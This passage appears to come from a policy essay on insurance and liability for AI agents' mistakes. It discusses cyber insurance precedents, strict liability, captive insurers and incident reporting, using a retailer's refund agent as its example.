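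Cyber insurance also sometimes discouraged companies from recording what had gone wrong. Legal costs were a large part of the cost of a breach, averaging $1.07 million per affected company, according to a 2015 study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite. Insurers often supplied a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and some of these lawyers didn't want a record of which safeguards were missing, in case it helped the other side in court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers lead these investigations partly because they can supposedly keep the findings confidential. Trout adds that some lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company.

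This weakens the main advantage of insuring an agent's mistakes directly. An insurer can learn which refund checks work only if someone records which checks were missing when the agent failed. If a lawyer keeps that out of the file, the insurer will know how much the bad refunds cost but not how to prevent more.

Trout thinks this account is out of date. Cyber insurers now continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses, and they agree on some controls every customer should have, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes require such controls. Trout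 disagrees with them about whether insurers can tell which controls work and whether customers have set them up properly.

It is harder to show that these requirements reduced losses. The German survey described earlier is only weak evidence that they did. Workers' compensation has a longer record. After American states made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Safer machinery must explain some of that fall, though insurers also encouraged employers to adopt it.

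Trout argues that even crude prices help, because a premium based on a company's size or its use of AI still rises as the company does more of something risky. However, if the retailer's premium depended on how many refunds the agent handled, the retailer could lower its premium by giving work back to employees, even if they made more mistakes, but not by supervising the agent better.

None of this strengthens the case for directors and officers insurance. Cyber insurers had more claims to learn from, a clearer idea of what they were trying to prevent, and about 20 years to work out how to prevent it. An insurer that waits for shareholder suits over AI agents would learn even more slowly.

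### Changing the law behind the policy

Insurers can only make companies pay for harm that the law makes someone pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a Californian policy report, makes this point against the idea that insurance could work without liability. If a retailer's AI agent wrongly refuses refunds and customers can't recover anything, an insurer has no reason to charge the retailer for those refusals.

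Stricter liability would also make it harder for insurers to save money through legal paperwork instead of safeguards. In the earlier example, better paperwork saved the insurers as much as better checks on refunds, at a tenth of the cost. This paperwork is meant to show that the company took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a customer harmed by the agent wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so the paperwork would save nothing, and insurers would have to reduce the agent's mistakes instead.

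The customer would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm, and the retailer controls the logs. Strict liability could therefore give a company and its insurer a new reason to keep poor records, unless the law also required good ones or assumed the agent had caused the harm when the logs were missing.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises the different objection that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Many victims already have insurance, such as health cover. If companies must also insure against the same injuries, they will pass on the cost in higher prices, so customers will in effect pay for cover twice. Geistfeld argues that this extra cost could outweigh the benefit even if strict liability made products safer. The objection is strongest for physical injuries and weaker for an unlawful rejection by a hiring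 agent or a wrongly refused refund, which people rarely insure themselves against.

Lawmakers have shown little interest in changes like this. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and CSIS doubts that Europe's revised law on defective products, which now covers software, will lead to many successful claims before 2030.

If AI insurance were compulsory, deploying companies would have to buy it even if they didn't want it. An insurer's refusal would also matter much more, because the retailer couldn't legally run its agent without a policy. But Trout, as described earlier, expects little from a rule that covers every deploying company. A narrower rule might cover only uses that can do serious harm, such as hiring, lending or medical care.

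A company could also meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary called a captive. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes barring captives that insure only their parent company, because they are not independent enough to restrain it. Directors and officers insurance already has this loophole. Delaware law has expressly allowed companies to buy the insurance through captives since February 2022, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A retailer that disliked its insurer's questions about AI agents could avoid them by setting up a captive, if it had enough money.

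Incident reporting has the widest support of any reform. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can make AI safer, want governments to require it, and Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to do much more, also favour it. CSIS recommends a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting a mistake gives them some protection from punishment. With an anonymous database, a retailer could report that its AI agent had approved bad refunds without identifying itself to investors' lawyers. Serious failures in health care and critical infrastructure would fall under a separate, compulsory system.

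Current reporting laws would not help an insurer judge a retailer. California requires large AI developers to report on risks and safeguards, and Illinois gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but neither law is aimed at companies that only use the models. Reports would also need to include how much each agent is used, because ten bad refunds would be alarming in 100 requests but reassuring in a million.

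Trout and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to disclose severe AI incidents, under rules similar to the SEC's for cyberattacks. This would affect directors and officers insurers most directly. If the retailer had to tell investors about the bad refunds within days of recognising how serious they were, fewer people would buy shares at the inflated price, and any class action would probably be smaller. But the reporting period would start only when someone at the retailer noticed the problem, so managers who never checked the refunds would have nothing to report.
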